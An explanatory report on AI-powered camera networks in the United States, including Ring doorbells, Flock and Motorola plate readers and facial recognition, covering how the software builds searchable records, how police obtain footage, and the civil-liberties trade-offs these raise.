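# AI camera networks on doorsteps and streets: civil liberties and local regulation

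## What are AI camera networks, and who runs them?

An AI camera network is a group of cameras that send images to shared storage, where software labels what each image shows, such as a plate number, a red pickup or a face. People can then search the images, often from far away. In the United States, households, homeowners' associations, shops, schools and police departments buy the cameras, and a few companies run the storage and search.

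Plate-reading cameras are decades old. *What We Know*, a Pew Research Center analysis (Seets, 2026), traces them to British terrorism investigations of the mid-1970s. *EFF's State Legislative Agenda to End ALPR Mass Surveillance* (Schwartz and Alajaji, 2026), written for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), dates their arrival in the United States to 1998. Linking cameras into networks is more recent. Flock Safety, now the leading American vendor of plate readers, was founded in 2017.

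### Four products

A video doorbell films whoever comes to the door, and any sidewalk or street in view, and sends an alert to the owner's phone. Amazon's Ring is the most important brand for this report. Krishnamoorthi (2026), a member of Congress who wrote to Ring about surveillance, said about 10 million Americans have a Ring doorbell.

An automated license plate reader (ALPR) sits on a roadside pole or a police car and takes a still photograph of every vehicle that passes. Software records the plate, time and place, often with the vehicle's make, color and marks such as a dent or bumper sticker. The Washington Examiner's *Flock CEO outlines policy changes after uproar over 'surveillance' network* stresses that a plate reader, unlike a red-light camera, doesn't need a violation to trigger it.

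Street cameras with video analysis record moving footage, and software picks out the people, vehicles or events in it. Police often gather these feeds in a "real-time crime center", a room where analysts watch live video and alerts. Hartford, Connecticut, has one, and SecurityInformed's *License plate recognition* describes a plan to add cameras at 50 more intersections. Some products now combine live video with plate reading. In April 2025 the police-equipment company Axon announced Outpost, a fixed unit that does both, according to the trade site Police1.

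Facial recognition is software that compares a face in an image with stored faces and returns likely matches. An investigator can run it on a still from a doorbell clip or a street camera. Live facial recognition runs continuously on a camera feed and sends an alert when a listed face appears. Ring has a household version called Familiar Faces. Amazon (2025) told Senator Edward Markey that the feature would reach customers that December, switched off by default, and that owners who turned it on could name regular visitors and get alerts such as "Emma at Front Door". Flock's plate readers do not use facial recognition, according to a Flock Safety fact sheet for local governments. A law against facial recognition would therefore not cover an ordinary plate reader.

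### What a network adds to a camera

Police can search a camera network by a car's description, as they did in the hunt for the Brown University gunman in December 2025. After the man killed two people and wounded eight, investigators had no name or plate number, only a tip about a gray Nissan with Florida plates. *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Providence police searched for that description across more than 70 Flock cameras with 30 days of stored history, and found that the car had passed 14 times since December 1. Police got the plate number from the images and used it to find the rental company. In under a week, they had traced the man to a storage unit in New Hampshire.

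A single camera would have recorded only some of those passes, and an officer would have had to guess which camera to check. The network had stored sightings before anyone had a reason to look at them, and one query searched them all. When towns share data, the same query can also cover other towns' cameras. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) describes a national Flock network in which police can look for a vehicle far beyond their own city limits.

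Police use these systems in two ways. They can keep a *hot list* of wanted plates, and the system alerts officers when a camera reads one of them. Motorola Solutions' *VehicleManager*, a sales brochure from September 2025, describes alerts that go to patrol cars, phones, dispatchers and crime-center analysts, and hot lists that one agency can share with another. Police can also run a *historical search* of stored records to see where a vehicle has been. If they don't have a plate number, they can search by description, using a query such as the brochure's "pickup truck with a ladder rack".

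The *retention period* is how long records stay in the system before deletion, which limits how far back a search can reach. Flock's default was 30 days until August 2026, when the company began recommending seven. Stateline's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network* (2026) reports that existing customers can keep their old setting and that every community still chooses its own retention period.

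*Data sharing* is a setting or agreement that lets other agencies search one agency's records. The *audit log* records who searched, when, what they searched for and the reason they gave. It is the main way to catch misuse after the fact, but it is only as informative as the reason an officer enters. Stateline, citing the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), reports that some officers typed vague or meaningless explanations before Flock replaced the free-text box with a list of approved reasons.

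### Who owns the camera, who holds the data, who may search

In a household system, the resident owns the doorbell camera and decides who sees the clips, which Amazon normally stores. Amazon says it has no mechanism for giving police a live view. It does hand over user information in response to a valid legal demand, and says it generally notifies the account owner first. Visitors and passersby have less control, and Amazon advises those who want a recording deleted to contact the device's owner.

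Homeowners' associations were Flock's first market, and after four years they still made up more than 40% of its business, by Gioino's account. Customers lease their Flock cameras, according to the security-industry body ASIS International. An association's records go to Flock's servers, and the association chooses who else may search them. SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* reports that Flock says it does not pass data from associations or businesses to police by default. This separation depends more on permissions than on separate systems, since an earlier ACLU paper described private and police customers' cameras feeding one centralized database run by Flock.

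Shops and shopping centers can buy from the same vendors as police. *Managing Your LPR Data*, a 2020 customer guide from Motorola Solutions, describes one platform for police and another for businesses, associations, casinos and parking firms. Businesses can send their license plate records to police but cannot receive police records. Axon's Community Connect program lets businesses and schools register cameras they already have and set the rules for when police may see live or recorded video. Police1 quotes an Axon representative calling the arrangement "totally optional and opt-in".

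A police department that buys a camera system sets the retention period and sharing rules, and the vendor holds the records on its behalf. Both Flock and Motorola say that the customer owns the data, but ownership does not settle what the vendor may do with its copy. In July 2026 the Los Angeles Police Department's inspector general published an audit of the department's Flock contracts. Gioino found in it one agreement that let Flock use data "for any purpose in Flock's sole discretion", and a clause under which Flock would keep all data for five years. The department responded by drafting language to bar vendors from training AI on city data. Copies held by other agencies raise a similar problem. According to Motorola's guide, an owner's retention period still applies to records it shares inside the system, but a city's deletion rule does not necessarily apply to a copy that another agency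 has already exported.

Police can also get license plate records that no town council or homeowner approved. Cars working for repossession companies carry plate readers, and Motorola keeps the records they collect in a separate commercial database, which it opens to police and business customers. According to its brochure, Motorola also sells a software-only subscription, so a police department without its own cameras can access the records that other agencies and businesses have chosen to share.

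### The companies and how they sell

Ring sells hardware to households and charges separately for services. SecurityInfoWatch's *At CES 2026, Ring and Amazon Push Security Into the Background* (2026) describes new AI features that require a compatible subscription plan, including spoken warnings tailored to what a person in view is doing. Ring also runs a channel where public agencies can communicate with users of its Neighbors app. Amazon counted 2,723 police departments on the channel in November 2025.

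Flock also sells subscriptions, mostly to governments. Its annual recurring revenue passed $500 million in the first half of 2026, Gioino reports, and in April the company put its own valuation at $8.3 billion. Flock built its business on plate readers, but over half of its new revenue now comes from other products, including video cameras, gunshot detectors, drones and search software. A "Safe City Subscription" on its website combines all of these under one contract and one invoice, so a council voting on plate readers may also be voting on the other products.

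Flock Safety cut 391 of its 1,409 jobs on December 2, 2026, after growing more slowly than it had expected, according to Newsday's *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026). The company said in *An Important Update on Our Team* that it would refocus on drones, "responsible LPR" and community safety. Some cities have canceled their contracts, although Flock said in August that it was still adding customers ten times as fast as it lost them.

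Motorola Solutions sells plate readers under the Vigilant name, alongside software for police records and crime centers. Axon, formerly called Taser, made stun devices and body cameras before it sold plate readers. Its Fusus software combines existing cameras, body cameras and drones into one live picture, and its Lightpost plate reader draws power from streetlights, according to a company manager in Stanford Law School's *Charley Moore* (2026). Axon is the much larger company. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Axon Enterprise Q3 2026* (2026) reports about $1.75 billion in recurring revenue from its software and services, most of it presumably unrelated to plate readers.

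Axon and Flock stopped working together in early 2025. In *Surveillance Profits and the Police*, a paper for the ACLU, Stanley and Yu (2026) suggest that the split may have been inevitable, because both companies now sell plate readers, cameras, drones, 911 services and crime centers. Each wants to supply the one system a department runs on. Alliances in this market do not last long. Axon announced a partnership with Ring in April 2025. Ring later arranged an integration with Flock, then dropped it in February 2026.

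State and federal grants, rather than the buyer's own budget, pay for many cameras. The Texas Tribune found that one Texas agency had used at least $30 million from a car insurance fee to fund Flock cameras for police before the governor ordered a pause in 2026.

### How large the networks are

In August 2026, Flock reported more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states and contracts with over 6,000 municipalities. DeFlock The USA, an activist site with no reason to favor Flock, found that the camera count was roughly right. Its *Flock's Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026) examined a researcher's dataset in September and found 123,638 cameras in service, along with 15,807 acoustic sensors. Other counts are somewhat lower. Sherman's *The Staggering Number Of Flock Cameras That Dot US Highways* (2026) gives 104,883, and Seets counts more than 100,000 using OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-made map that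 probably misses some cameras.

Customer numbers are less clear, because sources count communities, agencies and contracts as if they were the same thing. The usual figure for law enforcement is more than 5,000 agencies, though ASIS International gives 7,000. That is roughly 30 to 40 percent of the country's 17,000 or so agencies.

Flock's cameras make about 20 billion plate scans a month, or some 5,500 per camera per day, according to figures the company gave *The Washington Post* in August 2026 and cited by the advocacy group Young Americans for Liberty. The earlier ACLU paper, written when Flock was in 1,400 cities, reported that the company photographed a little over a billion vehicles a month. Motorola claimed in a 2025 brochure that it collects more than 100 million detections a day from 3,734 agencies and business partners, perhaps a sixth of Flock's present rate. Axon has released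 only a running total for its in-car readers, 8.1 billion plates, in an announcement published by its partner Ubicquia.

### The interests on each side

The objection to plate-reader networks, based on an interest in privacy of movement, is that the pictures accumulate. A single picture records a plate that anyone on the street could read, as Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, likes to point out when he calls the technology simple. American courts have long held that drivers on public roads cannot expect privacy there. But operators of large networks "can essentially reconstruct your entire daily life", including where a person sleeps, works and worships, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Gioino. Most of the people in the records are not suspected of anything, which is EFF's main complaint in *Automatic License Plate Readers (ALPRs)*.

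Anonymity is a related but separate interest. A stranger on a sidewalk who sees a face or a car cannot put a name to it. But a license plate can identify the car's registered owner, and facial recognition can identify someone on foot.

The software raises concerns about free association because it can link vehicles to one another. Motorola's brochure advertises "convoy analysis", which finds vehicles traveling together, and "associate analysis", which finds vehicles seen together repeatedly. The brochure gives drug traffickers and car thieves as examples, but the same query would work on the cars outside a union meeting, a mosque or a protest.

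Equal treatment depends on where the cameras stand, whom officers search for, and whether the software makes more mistakes about some groups than others. Fair process is about what happens after a match. Flock describes its alerts as leads that an officer should check by eye, but a driver whom police stop because of a mistaken alert can dispute it only afterward.

The competing interest is in finding people who have done serious harm and finding missing people alive. This is a civil interest too, because victims of crime have a claim on the state, and police in many places have had little to work with. The Brown case is a strong example, and officers who use the systems tend to value them highly. A deputy police chief in Flagstaff, Arizona, called plate readers "such a valuable piece of technology" while the city council was deciding whether to drop them. Flock estimates that its cameras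 helped with more than 1 million investigations in 2025. The estimate covers cases in which the cameras were of some use, including any that police would have solved without them.

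## How does the software turn a passing car or face into a searchable record?

Suppose a blue Subaru Outback with a roof rack and a college sticker passes a plate reader at 7:42 on a Monday morning. Nobody suspects the driver of anything. Within moments, the network will probably hold a record of the car that an officer in another county can find by its plate, color or sticker.

### Reading the plate

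The camera takes one or more still pictures, often with an infrared flash because plates reflect infrared light strongly, even at night. Some systems can scan nearly 2,000 plates a minute, according to the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which supports two people suing Norfolk, Virginia, over its cameras.

The software then has to find the plate in the picture. Older methods look for edges, because a row of dark characters on a light background has many of them. About 12% of the pixels in a real plate typically lie on an edge, according to *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (2026), a paper on driver assistance. Newer systems use a neural network trained on labeled examples. Kumar, Katare and Jain (2026) built one for American plates in *A Unified Framework for License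 Plate Identification and Character-Recognition*. For each possible plate, their network outputs the horizontal and vertical position of the center, the width, the height and a confidence score. The software discards low-scoring candidates and, where several overlap, keeps the best.

To read the plate, the network resizes the plate region to a standard strip and works across it from left to right. At each step it estimates how likely every letter and digit is, along with a "blank" that means no new character. If the best guesses run 7, 7, blank, K, K, the software merges the repeats, drops the blank and gets 7K. If a blank falls between two 7s, the software keeps both. This method lets developers train the network on the plate's text without marking where each character sits.

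All this takes very little computing power. On a small computer, Kumar and colleagues processed 147 images a second while drawing 9.4 watts, about as much as an LED bulb. The software read the whole plate correctly in 90.7% of test images. Google's Gemini model generated those images, so the result is weak evidence of how accurately cameras read plates on real roads.

The software also has to identify which state issued the plate, since two states can issue the same combination. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2026) describes one way to do this, again for driver assistance and not for police. The software first reads the state name or slogan on the plate and compares it with more than 90 known phrases. If its confidence reaches 0.60, it accepts the state and stops. Otherwise it moves to checks that require more computation, with a trained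 image classifier as the last resort.

Police products differ in how they use the state that issued a plate. Flock checks both the plate number and the issuing state against the hot list before it sends an alert, according to its chief executive in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026). Langley also says that the company retrains its models every week as plate designs change, and that it never sends officers an alert from a low-confidence read. Motorola's system uses the camera system's default state for alerts unless the user turns on "Validate registration state", according to the *VehicleManager 8.0 User Guide* (Motorola Solutions, 2025). With that setting off, an out-of-state car could presumably set off an alert meant for a local car with the same plate number.

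### What else goes into the record

Other classifiers analyze the image of the whole vehicle. Besides make, color and stickers, police can filter by body type and by back or top racks, according to a Flock Safety fact sheet. Motorola Solutions adds model and model year. Its software assigns each car the closest standard color, so a teal car may be recorded as blue or green, and an officer who searches for the wrong one may miss it.

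The system can record time and place without artificial intelligence, because it has a clock and a fixed camera's position is known. EFF and ACLU note that the record can also include the direction of travel and the lane, which places the car to within a few feet. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026), which took effect on March 30, also counts speed and GPS coordinates as plate-reader data. Its definition normally excludes footage from dashboard and body cameras, but the law covers that footage once software makes it searchable by plate, person or vehicle to track someone's movements.

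The record for the imaginary Subaru might contain the plate number and state, a confidence score, the description "Subaru, Outback, blue, top rack, sticker", the day and time (Monday, 7:42 a.m.), the location and direction (Maple Avenue, eastbound), and the photographs. The camera sends the record to the vendor's servers, usually over a cellular connection.

### The hot-list check and storage

The system compares the plate with its hot lists, some of which come from state and federal databases of stolen cars, wanted people and missing people. These lists need frequent updates, partly because an owner may get a stolen car back in the morning and find it still listed that evening. Washington's law requires agencies to check for updates at least every 24 hours.

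Officers can also add a plate by hand. In Motorola's software, they choose an alert type and who receives it, enter a case number and a reason, and can set the entry to expire after a set number of days. The software then alerts those people to any match, and an officer is supposed to check it by eye before acting.

Most cars don't match any hot list. In March 2026, Norfolk's police cameras detected more than a million vehicles, and less than 1% of them matched one, according to EFF and ACLU. The system stores the Subaru's record with the rest until the retention period ends. Flock has announced an "Evidence Mode" that lets detectives keep particular records longer when they need them for an active investigation.

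### Searching for a known plate

Three weeks later, a detective wants to know where the Subaru has been. In Motorola's software, the search button doesn't work until the detective enters a case or report number and a reason. Flock has gradually added requirements to its search form. Colwell told customers in *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety* that every search had required an offense type since December 2025. Langley said in August 2026 that Flock would require case codes from all police customers by the end of the year. Officers can skip the code in an emergency, but the system will flag the search for an administrator. None of these entries shows that the case is real or that the car is connected to it.

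The search covers the agency's own cameras and any that others have shared with it. In Norfolk, police control 176 plate readers and can also see data from 43 more inside the city that belong to businesses and other owners. Agencies that opt in to Flock's national lookup can search each other's data from anywhere in the country, The Texas Tribune reports. Agencies can limit this sharing by blocking keywords, which keeps their data out of any search containing those words, according to Colwell's letter. In August Flock announced a filter by offense, which would let a city allow a neighbor's stolen-car searches but refuse its immigration searches.

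The search returns a list of sightings with photographs, times and approximate addresses, and pins on a map. The audit log records the search, and Washington now requires that log to include the case number and the locations of the cameras. Courts are still deciding whether police should need a warrant for such a search.

### What a month of sightings reveals

The detective's search for the imaginary Subaru might return 51 sightings over 30 days.

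| Camera | Usual day and time | Sightings |
|---|---|---|
| Entrance to a subdivision, outbound | Weekdays, about 7:40 a.m. | 17 |
| Entrance to a subdivision, inbound | Weekdays, about 6 p.m. | 14 |
| Road beside a hospital | Weekdays, about 8:05 a.m. | 12 |
| Street with a church | Sundays, about 9:50 a.m. | 4 |
| Street with a community hall | Thursdays, about 6:55 p.m. | 4 |

The car leaves the subdivision in the morning and returns in the evening, so it probably spends the night there. It reaches the hospital at the start of the working day and isn't recorded anywhere else until evening. A patient would rarely keep those hours for weeks, so the driver probably works there. Trips on Sunday mornings suggest that the driver goes to church. The detective can also look up what happens at the hall the car visits on Thursdays at seven. If it is a meeting for recovering alcoholics, the driver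 may be in recovery and may not have told close friends.

Police could have found the owner's registered address without any cameras, but the sightings also show where the car usually goes during the week, and can show that it is no longer kept at that address overnight. Nothing in the table identifies the driver, and a street camera cannot show which door anyone went through. Missing a few passes hardly matters, because the pattern comes from repeated sightings.

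Keeping records for seven days instead of 30 would limit what a search can reveal, though less than one might expect. The detective would have perhaps four morning departures, three returns and three passes by the hospital, so home and work would still be fairly easy to guess. The hall would appear only once, on a Thursday evening, and a single record could have many explanations.

Motorola's software automates some of this reasoning. An officer who clicks "Analyze Plate" sees the vehicle's most recent location and the one it visits most. For each location, the program draws a heat map of sightings by hour and day of the week, estimates what kind of buildings are there, and calculates a "locator score" for how likely the vehicle is to return. Another field, "Most likely to locate", gives the day and time when the vehicle most often visits a residential area. Motorola Solutions doesn't give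 the formula for the score in its guide, so an officer would have trouble judging how much to rely on it.

### Searching without a full plate

Witnesses often remember only part of a plate. In Motorola's software, an officer can replace a missing character with a question mark, which matches any of 36 letters and digits, or use other symbols for "any letter" and "any digit". A "Common Misreads" option adds characters that look alike, such as O, 0 and Q. For the plate ABC123, the substitutions in the company's own example produce 216 different strings, including the original. The option helps find a car whose plate a camera misread, but it can also return cars unrelated to the case.

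If there is no plate, the officer can filter by make, color and the other stored labels, or describe the car in plain language. Flock opened early access to plain-language search in February 2025. Flock Safety's *The Future of Investigations* (2025) gives the examples "blue SUV with a racing stripe" and "white F-150 with a ladder in the back". On the company's product page, an analyst with the Elk Grove police describes looking through as many as 6,000 results by hand before, and now getting three cars with one click. This is a vendor's testimonial, but the claim that the search saves time is believable, since software can sort thousands of pictures by a visible detail much faster than a person can.

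Motorola's equivalent is a chat feature called Assist, which an agency's administrator has to turn on. It accepts requests such as "Yellow vans with writing on the side" and can combine them with places and dates. As of September 2025, Assist could search only the previous 90 days and could not handle statements containing "and/or". Motorola Solutions also warned that some vehicle attributes could produce false positives.

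Langley reports that more than 90% of searches without a full plate look back a week or less, and he cites this figure to support Flock's new seven-day default. The figure is weaker evidence about searches with a full plate, which he doesn't mention and which may well look back further.

The software can also check a vehicle's appearance against its plate number. Flock's "Plate Swap Insights" looks for one plate on several vehicles over the past 30 days, a sign that someone has moved a stolen plate from car to car.

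### Finding vehicles that travel together

A companion search looks for vehicles that repeatedly appear near a target car. In Motorola's version for fixed cameras, the officer sets how many seconds before or after the target another vehicle may pass the same camera, and how many times this must happen. For readers mounted on moving cars, the officer sets the window in minutes, along with a minimum number of locations and a minimum distance between them. The minimum distance presumably excludes neighbors, whose parked cars a patrol car would repeatedly photograph together. Flock sells a similar tool, "Convoy Search", and the ACLU reported in July 2025 that the company advertises it as a way to "uncover vehicles frequently seen together".

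The results depend heavily on the settings. On a road that carries ten cars a minute, a window of 30 seconds on either side takes in about ten other cars each time the Subaru passes. Most will never appear again, but anyone from the subdivision who starts work at the same hour could easily pass within that window five or six times in a month without having met the driver. Raising the minimum number of shared passes removes some of these coincidences, but also removes real companions who rode along only twice.

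A related search starts from places and doesn't require a suspect. In Motorola's software, an officer investigating a string of burglaries can enter up to ten locations, each with its own time window, and search for plates that appeared at two or more. The search is most useful when the places are far apart and the windows are short, because few innocent drivers will have been at more than one of them at those times.

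### How software compares faces

Facial recognition also begins with a detector, which draws a box around each face in an image. The software rotates and scales the face to a standard position, then passes it through a neural network that turns it into a list of numbers, commonly a few hundred, called a *template* or embedding. The individual numbers don't correspond to simple features such as the width of a nose. Developers train the network on photographs of many people until two pictures of the same person usually produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones.

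To compare two faces, the software calculates a *similarity score* from their templates. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between them. For templates *a* and *b*, the score is

*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom corrects for their overall size. The score is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The score isn't a probability, so 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance that the two pictures show the same person. A score of 0.7 from one company's software may also mean something quite different from 0.7 in another's.

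Two photographs of one face never produce exactly the same template, so the software scores how similar two templates are, and someone has to choose a *threshold*, the lowest score that counts as a possible match. Raising the threshold makes the system miss more genuine matches, particularly in dim or angled pictures, while lowering it makes the system accept more strangers who look alike. Plates are simpler because, once the software has read the characters, they either match an entry on the hot list or they don't.

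*One-to-one verification* checks whether a person is who they claim to be. A phone does this when it compares the face in front of it with its owner's. The software makes one comparison, usually with the person's knowledge and cooperation.

*One-to-many search* is used to find out who an unknown person might be. An investigator submits a still from a doorbell clip, and the software compares it with every template in a gallery, such as a county's booking photographs, and returns the candidates with the highest scores. Some systems can return a fixed number of candidates however low the scores are, in which case the search produces a top candidate even if the person in the clip isn't in the gallery. A larger gallery also contains more people who might resemble the person by chance.

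In *live facial recognition*, the software makes a template for each usable face that passes a camera, compares it with a watch list and sends an alert if a score exceeds the threshold. Plate readers send a similar alert when a license plate matches a hot list.

If a system keeps templates from recorded video, an investigator can also search in reverse, starting with a known face and looking for where it has appeared. The result is similar to the Subaru's list of sightings.

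### Searching street video for people and objects

Ordinary street video contains people, bicycles, bags and dogs as well as cars, and software can index them without recognizing a face. Flock Group's *System and method for object based query of video content* (2020), a patent that lists Langley as an inventor, describes the basic design. The system takes video from unrelated sources, identifies the objects in it, and stores each object's class and features with a confidence score, a time and a place. It then compares an object's "fingerprint data" across frames and video streams to improve the confidence score. Patents don't necessarily describe actual products, but this one is close to what Flock now sells.

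With an index of fixed labels, users can search only for things the developers chose to label. They can't search for a cowboy hat, for example, if there is no label for one. Newer systems avoid this limit by using models trained on pictures paired with written descriptions. These models turn both images and sentences into lists of numbers, so that the list for a picture of a man in a cowboy hat is close to the list for the words "man in a cowboy hat". The search then works much like a face search, except that the software compares each picture with a sentence instead of another face. As with a face search, the closest match may still be a poor one.

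Police already search for people by description. Flock Safety's current product page, *Flock FreeForm*, gives "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" as a sample search and says the tool works without facial recognition. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found in July 2026 that police had run at least hundreds of searches for people, including one for "person on skateboard", sometimes across many hundreds of cameras at once. These searches need full video cameras. The plate readers that make up most of Flock's network return only vehicles.

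FreeForm can also watch for people who haven't yet appeared on camera. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*, which summarizes a WIRED investigation, describes a watch list that monitors part of a city until a person who fits a description, such as "person wearing scrubs", comes into view. Outside the Subaru driver's hospital, that description would trigger alerts throughout the day. Flock blocks some search terms related to race, ethnicity and religion, according to TechRadar, but some of the searches 404 Media reviewed mentioned race.

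A search accurately described as "without facial recognition" can still offer less anonymity than the phrase may suggest. A description of clothing can be enough to follow one person from camera to camera for an afternoon. If that person then gets into a car, the license plate can reveal a name.

### Tools still in testing or only announced

According to the ACLU, Flock has announced that police will be able to request live feeds or 15-second clips from its plate readers, which have so far supplied still pictures. The ACLU expects that natural-language search could then extend to the people in and around the cars. That would make person search available on far more cameras than it is today.

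In August 2026, a small group of police agencies was testing a more ambitious tool, OS Investigate. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* recounts how WIRED's reporters reconstructed it from files exposed by Flock's own login pages. The tool can connect plate scans with police case files, arrest records, 911 logs and commercial identity databases. Of the ready-made prompts WIRED examined, 19 look for patterns of behavior, and 14 need no plate, name or physical description. One finds vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days. Another looks for likely witnesses by finding the vehicles seen most often in a neighborhood over the past 14 days. In a town that keeps scans for only seven days, that search would have half the data.

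WIRED's reporters could see the prompts and search forms but not the instructions given to the model or the checks on Flock's servers, so the finished product may behave differently. Flock did not dispute the features they described. The company said the tool was separate from its plate-reader product and that the tool's capabilities might change before any wider release.

The shop prompt is a new kind of search because it begins with a habit, whereas an ordinary historical search begins with a car that someone has connected to a crime, however loosely. Delivery drivers, sales representatives and people looking for a sofa have the same habit.

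## How do home doorbell cameras reach the police?

Police have to get each Ring doorbell clip from the camera's owner or from Ring, which stores it. They have no search page for Ring doorbells like the one they use for Flock's plate readers.

| Route | Who decides | What police get | When the owner learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner shares a clip | The owner | The chosen clip | Immediately |
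| Public request to a neighborhood | Each owner who sees it | Whatever owners send | When the request appears |
| Subpoena served on Ring | Usually police or a prosecutor, without a judge | Account details, no video | Normally before Ring complies |
| Search warrant served on Ring | A judge | Account details and video | Normally before Ring complies |
| Emergency request to Ring | Ring | Video, if Ring agrees | Normally afterward |

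### Asking the owner

An owner can send police a clip from the Ring app or post it to Neighbors, Ring's online neighborhood-watch network. Partner police departments can watch anything that users post there publicly. Departments are still joining. *Fond du Lac Police offering "Ring Neighbors" platform* (Raflik, 2026) reports that the department in Fond du Lac, Wisconsin, signed up in August 2026. Justin Brookman, quoted in Consumer Reports' *Ring Privacy and Security Settings You Should Check Right Now*, warns that owners who share a clip have no say over how long police keep it or what they do with it.

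Ring has changed its process for police footage requests several times. Officers used to email Ring users directly, which critics said let them avoid getting a warrant. Vantine (2022), in a University of Richmond law journal, says Ring introduced Request for Assistance in 2021 because of this objection. The new process required police to post their requests in the Neighbors feed, where residents could read them and decide whether to respond.

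In January 2024, Ring withdrew the tool police used to post public requests for footage. EFF (2024) called this a step in the right direction after what it described as years of "cozy relationships with police". But the posts had let residents see what police were asking for, whereas warrants and emergency requests go to the company, out of public view.

In 2025 Ring brought the idea back as Community Requests, working through Axon, a company that sells police technology. Police1 reports that an agency investigating a crime can request footage from a particular area but must do so through another company's evidence-management platform. Owners can send clips, ignore the request, or hide all such requests. Ring says it keeps a public, searchable record of every request. For residents this is much like the 2021 tool, and the main change is that police requests now reach Ring through an outside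 company.

Ring's best example is the Brown University shooting. In its February statement, Ring (2026) said that seven neighbors answered a Providence police request within hours and sent 168 videos, one of which led police to a key witness who helped them identify the gunman's car. Flock's cameras are also credited with finding that car. Both accounts can be true, because the witness could have supplied the description that police then searched for, but neither company can claim all the credit.

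### Serving a demand on the company

Police can go to Ring if an owner refuses or if they would rather not ask the owner. Ring's *Law Enforcement Legal Process Guidelines* distinguish "content", such as video, from account details such as names, addresses and billing information. Police can get account details with a subpoena, but Ring requires a search warrant for video. Ring says it objects to overbroad demands, such as a subpoena for the location of every Ring device in a city.

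Ring usually notifies account owners when police seek their data, unless the law forbids it or Ring sees clear signs of illegal conduct involving its products. Police can ask Ring to preserve a user's data for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek a warrant. Ring stores subscribers' videos for 180 days by default, according to Consumer Reports, but owners can cut this to as little as one day, which leaves much less video for police to request.

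Where figures have been published, most legal demands for doorbell camera data have been search warrants. In 2019 Ring processed 536 search warrants and provided at least some of the requested information for 423 of them (79%), according to its *Law Enforcement Information Requests*. It did so for 43% of subpoenas. Legal demands to Ring rose 65% in 2021, and more than 85% of them were search warrants, according to the privacy association IAPP. An apparent copy of a Gizmodo article at gizmode.pages.dev reports that Ring received over 2,000 government requests in the first half of 2023 and handed over video in response to 40% of them.

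Emergency disclosure is rarer than disclosure under a warrant but has caused more argument. Federal law lets a company give police customer records without a warrant or consent if it believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious physical injury and that the information cannot wait. The law does not require disclosure, so Ring decides, and no judge reviews the request first. According to Fortune (2022), Amazon told Senator Markey that Ring had done this 11 times in the first half of 2022 and that each case involved imminent danger. The owner usually hears about the disclosure only afterward, and Ring can withhold that notice if it thinks telling the owner would be dangerous or counterproductive. EFF doubts that either Ring or the police can be trusted to decide what counts as an emergency.

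### Search Party and the canceled Flock link

In October 2025 Ring and Flock announced that Flock's customers would also be able to send Community Requests, a plan Ring later called off. Police using Flock's Nova or FlockOS software would have given the place and time of an incident and asked nearby owners for video, according to Engadget's *Ring calls off partnership with police surveillance provider Flock Safety*. Although owners could have declined, the plan would have connected the best-known doorbell brand to the largest network of plate readers.

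The plan got much more attention after Ring advertised a different feature, Search Party, during the Super Bowl on February 8, 2026. When someone reports a lost dog in the Ring app, Search Party checks recordings from nearby outdoor cameras for a possible match. If it finds one, it shows the camera's owner the clip beside a photo of the dog, and the owner can choose whether to share it. A second version looks for wildfires. In the ad, Ring said the feature had found more than a dog a day but did not say whether owners could opt out, according to BGR's *Ring Cancels Flock Safety Partnership Following Public Boycott*.

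Search Party is on by default for cameras that save video to Ring's cloud. Owners can opt out, but Krishnamoorthi counted six steps to do so in his letter to Ring. The default matters because the software scans an owner's recordings without asking each time, and Ring asks permission only to share a clip.

People who saw the ad wondered whether Ring could search for a person in the same way. Krishnamoorthi cited a leaked email in which Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, reportedly told staff that Search Party was "first for finding dogs" and that Ring would extend it or similar features to "zero out crime in neighborhoods". The email suggests an ambition but does not show that Ring had built such a tool. EFF had already asked Ring whether it would have the technical ability, if police compelled it, to identify every camera that had detected a particular face, and whether Amazon had discussed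 this with police. In written answers that EFF published in November 2025, Ring (2025) replied only "No" to both questions.

Ring and Flock canceled their plan on February 12, four days after the game. Ring said the integration would have taken far more time and money than it expected. Both companies said it had never launched and no Ring customer's video had gone to Flock. Markey (2026) pointed instead to his own oversight and the public backlash. Ring's explanation could be true, but given the timing, the backlash probably played a part. Some Ring users had claimed on Reddit that their footage might reach Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) through Flock, but this could not have happened through an integration that never launched.

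Privacy Guides' *Amazon Cancels Ring Partnership with Flock* (2026) points out that Ring's Community Requests continued through Axon after the Flock partnership ended. In October 2026, the campaign group Fight for the Future still advised people to turn off their Ring cameras for Halloween. Its *Ring = ICE* cites Axon's ties to Customs and Border Protection and Ring's new facial recognition.

### Familiar Faces

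Ring's Familiar Faces feature, which works on its 2K and 4K cameras, can announce "Emma at Front Door". An owner can name up to 50 people. To recognize Emma, the software has to check the face of every visitor, including people the owner has never named. Ring told EFF that it does this checking on its servers and does not use the face data to train its software.

When EFF asked Ring to promise that the feature would always stay off by default, Ring replied only that customers control whether to turn it on. Ring doesn't offer it in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, because of biometric privacy laws there. Elsewhere, Ring leaves it to the owner to get any consent needed from other people. When EFF asked whether Ring would seek consent from anyone other than the owner, Ring pointed to an in-app message reminding customers to follow any law that requires consent.

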